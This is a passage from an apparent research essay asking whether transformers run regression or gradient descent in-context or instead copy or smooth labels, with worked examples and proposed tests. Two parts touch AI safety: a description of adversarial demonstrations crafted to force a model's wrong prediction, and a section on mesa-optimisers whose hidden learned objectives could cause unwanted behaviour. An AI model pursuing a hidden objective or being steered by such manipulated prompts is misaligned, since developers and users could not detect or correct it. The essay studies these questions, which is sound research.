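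Garg and colleagues ran two further checks that count against nearest-neighbour methods. In one, they gave each input component the same sign in every demonstration, so the query usually lay in a different region from all the demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations, the model's error was 0.004, far below that of a three-neighbour average. In the other, they calculated how the prediction changes as the query moves. With at least 20 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the direction of fastest change matched the true coefficient vector almost perfectly. If the model copied the nearest demonstration's label, its prediction would not change until a different demonstration became the nearest.

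Garg and colleagues conclude that their model encodes a learning algorithm, but they leave open whether large language models do the same. Akyürek and colleagues go further and propose that trained models follow known algorithms. Their preliminary evidence is that they could decode coefficient vectors and sums of products such as $X^\top y$ from the later layers' activations.

However, a model may reproduce a specialised system's outputs without reproducing its computation, as Rezaee (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Replacement*. On noiseless data, for example, least squares, many gradient steps and Newton's method (which also uses the curvature of the loss) all arrive at the same prediction. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) tries to distinguish these methods by fitting a new readout after every layer to see how quickly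 the predictions improve with depth. It argues that the Transformer uses a method like Newton's, which converges much faster than gradient descent.

Some studies have looked for a particular method in the weights. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a small transformer that computes the least-squares formula for a single input variable, using layer normalisation to divide. In some runs, models trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights mainly used the same method. But another mechanism also contributed to the fit, and one run may not have used normalisation for the division. The models were trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, so it is less surprising that they computed it. A later paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), also reports that its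 construction doesn't fully explain the trained model.

*Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (2026) trained a constrained linear transformer and recovered the inverse covariance matrix that least squares needs. This result supports only a limited form of the training claim, because a fixed matrix can correct for only one input covariance.

Two models trained in the same way may use different methods. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered demonstrations so that a transformer would predict a chosen wrong value, then gave the altered prompts to other models. Among models with three or six layers, the attacks usually transferred between models that differed only in their random starting weights. They transferred less well between larger models, and poorly between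 transformers and least squares. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because models with different parameters could implement the same algorithm and still fail on different inputs.

### The argument from dominance

The argument against implicit regression has three premises:

1. Regression combines all the demonstrations.
2. In some conditions, the model's prediction follows one label.
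3. A model that ran regression would run it in all conditions.

If all three are true, the model does not run regression.

The premise that regression combines all the demonstrations is false if it means that every label has a substantial influence. The earlier leverage calculation gave one distant example 92 per cent of the label influence under least squares. Anwar and colleagues prove a related result for linear transformers that perform one gradient step. If an attacker replaces one demonstration with $(x', y')$, the new demonstration contributes

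$$\frac{\eta}{n}\,(x' \cdot x)\,y'$$

to the prediction. As long as $x' \cdot x$ is not zero, some value of $y'$ produces any output the attacker wants. Least squares is equally exposed, because its prediction is also linear in the labels.

Least squares can even copy a single label. With at most $d$ demonstrations and linearly independent inputs, it fits every label exactly. If the query equals one of those inputs, the prediction is that demonstration's label, and the other labels have no influence. When Garg and colleagues tested queries that matched a demonstration's input, the error was 0.001 with 10 demonstrations in 20 dimensions. Either copying or least squares would produce an error this low.

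Testing whether a prediction follows one label requires measuring how much that label affects the prediction, not just finding an attention head that concentrates on one example. Anwar and colleagues come close to measuring this in eight-layer GPT-2-style models. With 40 demonstrations, they could force a chosen prediction by changing the input of just one, but when they changed only labels, they generally had to change several.

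That result is hard to reconcile with exact least squares, in which a large enough change to almost any label can move the prediction anywhere. But it doesn't establish that the influence was spread out, because the attacked demonstrations were chosen at random, and a model that copied one label would also have resisted most attacks on a single label.

A model may count as running regression even if it fails to do so in some conditions, depending on what "running" an algorithm means. A least-squares program gives wrong answers when its numbers exceed the range the computer can represent, but we still call it a least-squares program. A trained network could likewise implement regression accurately over the range of its training data and fail outside it.

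The conclusion is also narrower than it may appear, because the nearest-neighbour rule is itself a learning algorithm. A model that followed this rule in every prompt would still be running a learning algorithm in its forward pass, even though it would not be fitting coefficients.

A more careful argument avoids these problems by considering a prompt within the training range for which least squares gives every label a small share of the influence. If one label has more than 90 per cent of the influence on the model's prediction, the model is not running least squares on that prompt. This conclusion applies only to that prompt, and so far nobody has published the measurement needed to reach it.

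### Would an approximate regression fail so badly?

Critics reply that a regression algorithm with limited accuracy should fail gradually, while trained transformers fail suddenly. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest numbers in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained transformers on noiseless problems with 20 demonstrations in five dimensions. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than extra steps of gradient descent would, but the mean squared error stalled at around $10^{-8}$ even with 64 layers. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller, close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

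They then drew the coefficients from a distribution ten times as wide, which also made the labels about ten times as large. The larger labels alone would raise the squared error a hundredfold, but the error of Liu and colleagues' 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of $10^8$, while gradient descent remained accurate. Naim and colleagues found the same kind of failure with polynomials. Hill and colleagues argue from their subspace experiments that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how transformers generalise. They add that even on familiar prompts, their transformers' error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

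These failures rule out rounding error, but a network can be inaccurate in other ways. Every regression method has to multiply numbers from the prompt together. Liu and colleagues prove that one softmax attention head cannot square its input exactly for all inputs, so a transformer may have to approximate products. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with an error of about $10^{-8}$, but eight-layer transformers only reached $10^{-6}$ on multiplication.

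An approximate product can be very accurate inside the training range and inaccurate just outside it. Suppose a network represents $u^2$ by 100 straight segments between −1 and 1 and extends the last segment beyond 1. Inside the range, the error is at most 0.0001. At $u = 2$ the network returns 2.98 instead of 4, and at $u = 10$ it returns 18.8 instead of 100. An otherwise correct regression built from such products would fail about as suddenly as the trained transformers do.

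Liu and colleagues' other models give this explanation some support. They trained two architectures that multiply numbers directly, one of them linear attention, to perform single steps of gradient descent. Applied repeatedly, these models reached an error of about $10^{-13}$, and larger coefficients reduced their accuracy far less. But the training target was the gradient step itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exact multiplication.

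Hill and colleagues' result needs a different explanation. Training may leave part of the first layer at its random starting values, which would distort inputs in new directions, but the later layers might still contain a working algorithm. This defence narrows the training claim to prompts like those in training. Garg and colleagues' results fit that weaker claim. After training on inputs that covered all directions, their model stayed close to least squares on several kinds of unfamiliar prompts, including noisy labels and inputs confined to a subspace.

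The observed failures are therefore evidence against a general-purpose regression routine inside these transformers. They do not show that the model copies a label, and it may still perform approximate regression within the training range.

### Gradient descent in pretrained language models

The language-model claim matters for AI safety because, if true, ordinary language models would be mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself runs an optimisation, with an objective that emerged from training rather than one its developers wrote. Anwar and colleagues use the term for linear transformers that learn to perform a gradient step.

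The objective in those small models is harmless because it is the squared error on the demonstrations in one prompt. A language model that had learned to optimise for other purposes would be more concerning. Its internal objective could match the training objective on familiar data but lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere, and developers could not infer it from the training loss. Copying one label requires no internal objective, so evidence of copying would weaken this reason for concern.

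*Context Collapse* (2026) presents gradient descent and Bayesian inference as the two main explanations of in-context learning in language models. The evidence it cites for gradient descent comes from models trained on regression tasks, where the examples in a prompt of random numbers contain all the available information about the function. Language models learn from ordinary text, and the examples in their prompts often serve mainly to indicate which question to answer. When a prompt lists France and Paris, then England and London, then Germany, the model completes it with a fact it learned in training.

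Dai and colleagues (2023) looked for gradient descent in real language models. They compared how a model's internal vectors changed when it saw examples in its prompt and when it was fine-tuned on the same examples, and found that the two changes were more similar than chance would predict. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with language models of 1.3 billion parameters and found a flaw in one of the similarity measures. It rescaled the vectors before subtracting the original state, so two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical directions.

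With the flaw corrected, the scores were low, and untrained models with random weights did about as well. The table gives averages over the five datasets that Deutch and colleagues report for this comparison.

| Similarity between the effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.15 |

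An untrained model can't learn from demonstrations, so its score can't reflect a learned algorithm. The similarity in attention outputs is therefore no evidence for gradient descent. The attention scores are less clear, because the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets.

Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning, which they call layer causality. When a model reads demonstrations, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, a layer's update also depends on later layers, because the gradient passes backwards through the network. They designed a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer from its own prediction of the next word. Across six datasets, it raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. These values are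 still low, and larger updates may account for part of the improvement.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that earlier studies trained models specifically for in-context learning and used constructed weights unlike those of real language models. They also note that the order of the demonstrations can't affect a gradient step on the whole prompt, because the step adds up the examples. Updating after each example makes the order matter, but they found that gradient descent and in-context learning still differed in their sensitivity to it. In experiments with LLaMA-7B, the two also changed the model's output probabilities differently, and how well they agreed depended on the dataset and the number of demonstrations. They conclude that the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

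Supporters of implicit regression can reply that the critics tested a stronger claim than von Oswald and colleagues made. As Deutch and colleagues note, "gradient descent" has two meanings here. Dai and colleagues meant updates to the language model's own weights, which involve an extremely complicated gradient. Von Oswald and colleagues meant updates to a small function, such as a linear one, that the activations represent. A language model could fit such a function to a prompt of numbers without imitating its own fine-tuning. Vacareanu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus came close to linear regression on prompts of this kind, but they measured only its predictions, not how it computed them.

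### Context as a weight update

A different argument appears to support the language-model claim without any assumptions about the task. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a change to its weights. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer at the query position without the demonstrations, and $a'$ its output with them. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight matrix $W$. Define

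$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Since $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, multiplying by $a$ gives $\Delta W\, a = W(a' - a)$, and therefore

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a' .$$

The block's output stays the same if we remove the demonstrations and change the weights by $\Delta W$. If $a$ is not zero, $\Delta W$ is the smallest weight change that does this, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row.

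*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every position and every block, including blocks with layer normalisation. Dherin and colleagues found that the two sides of the identity agreed to about $10^{-6}$ in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

The result is correct, but it can't distinguish averaging from copying, because the formula contains only the attention layer's output and not the way the layer computed it. The worked example from the first section makes this concrete. Suppose that the attention output has two components, a constant 1 and a slot for the predicted label. Without demonstrations it is $a = (1, 0)$, and with them it is $a' = (1, \hat y)$. The next layer reads the label slot, so $W = (0, 1)$. The formula then gives

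$$\Delta W = (\hat y, 0).$$

The update is $(7.18, 0)$ when the head averages with the original scores and $(10.89, 0)$ when it nearly copies the first demonstration's label. Both updates have rank one and reproduce the block's output exactly, but so would the update for a head that returned a random number.

Dherin and colleagues also write the updates from successive demonstrations as steps of gradient descent, and they acknowledge that this form follows from algebra. For any sequence of weight changes $G_i$, one can define the loss $L_i(W) = -\operatorname{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$, and a gradient step of size $h$ on that loss produces exactly $G_i$. Because the loss is defined from the update, we can't use it to infer an objective that the model was optimizing. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model.

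Dherin and colleagues respond to this concern by pointing to the content of the updates, which measure how much each added demonstration changes the attention output. With linear attention and suitable weights, the updates add up to one gradient step on the squared error. They also took a transformer trained for regression and fine-tuned it on the examples from its prompt. Fine-tuning and the implicit updates reduced the test error at a similar rate, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. This evidence comes from models trained for regression, so it bears on the training claim and not on language models.

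The update also depends on the query, while least squares fits one coefficient vector and uses it for every query. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single weight change that works for many queries. In a one-layer model, a change fitted to up to 100 queries also approximated the model's predictions well on new queries. A fixed change is closer to what regression would produce, but we could only learn how many demonstrations it depends on by measuring label influence.

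### Tests that separate copying, smoothing and regression

Changing the prompt and measuring the prediction can distinguish these methods more directly. The table lists several changes to the worked example, where the query is $(1, 0)$ and the labels are 11, 5 and −10. Copying returns the nearest demonstration's label, and smoothing uses the softmax with the original scores.

| Change to the prompt | Copying | Smoothing | Least squares |
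|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 7.18 | 10 |
| Raise the label −10 to −9 | 11 | 7.28 | 9.32 |
| Duplicate the demonstration labelled −10 | 11 | 5.58 | 10 |
| Double all inputs, including the query | 11 | 10.75 | 10 |
| Double all labels | 22 | 14.36 | 20 |
| Add 1 to every label | 12 | 8.18 | 9.48 |
| Add label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and lengthen the prompt | Noise error stays at $\sigma^2$ | Noise error falls, but bias can remain | Noise error falls towards zero |

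Changing one label distinguishes all three methods, because the least-squares prediction can move in the opposite direction from the label. But a response like this doesn't prove that a model runs least squares, since two opposing softmax heads can also produce it. Researchers should repeat the test for every label and compare the full set of responses with the least-squares coefficients.

Whether a test can distinguish copying from least squares also depends on the prompt. Suppose the inputs have 20 dimensions and the query matches one of the demonstrations. With at most 20 demonstrations, raising the matching demonstration's label by 1 raises the prediction by 1 under both copying and least squares. With 40 demonstrations, the prediction still rises by 1 under copying, but under least squares it rises by $d/n = 20/40 = 0.5$ on average.

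In this example, duplicating a demonstration changes only the smoothing prediction. The duplicate gives the label −10 more weight in the softmax average, but the nearest label stays the same, and so does the least-squares line, which already passes through the duplicated point. With noisy labels, the least-squares line also moves, because the duplicated point counts twice in the squared error. The duplicated demonstration should not be the nearest one, because a model that copies the nearest label could then switch from the original to the duplicate without changing its prediction.

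Label noise becomes informative only in sufficiently long prompts. For Gaussian inputs, it adds an average squared error of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n - d - 1}$$

to least squares when $n$ is greater than $d + 1$. In 20 dimensions this is $1.05\sigma^2$ with 40 demonstrations, slightly more than the $\sigma^2$ that copying would add. With 400 demonstrations it is only $0.05\sigma^2$. The formula also predicts a peak when the number of demonstrations is close to the dimension, because the fit then follows the noise in nearly every label. Garg and colleagues' transformer showed this peak when they added noise at test time, although it had never seen noisy labels in training. Copying and smoothing with fixed scores have no reason to produce a peak at that length, so this is some of the best behavioural evidence for a method like least squares.

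Rescaling the inputs distinguishes smoothing from the other two methods, because doubling every input quadruples the scores. Garg and colleagues ran a version of this test with 40 demonstrations and kept the coefficients fixed, so the labels scaled with the inputs.

| Factor | Error after rescaling the inputs | Error after rescaling the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
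| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.028 |

Least squares would have no error in any of these cases. The model got worse in both directions, as would a smoother tuned to one score scale or an approximate regression whose products are accurate only for inputs of a certain size. Measuring the label influences at each scale would help distinguish these two explanations. In a smoother, larger inputs concentrate the influence on the nearest demonstrations, but an approximate regression need not do this.

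Adding a constant to every label can distinguish least squares from copying and smoothing. With copying or smoothing, the prediction shifts by that constant, because the weights sum to one. The least-squares coefficients in the worked example sum to −0.52, so adding 1 to each label lowers the prediction by 0.52. This difference disappears if the regression also fits a constant term, so the comparison should include both forms of least squares. Rescaling the labels can't separate the three methods, because they all pass the equivariance test described earlier, which Garg and colleagues' model nearly passed for factors up to 2.
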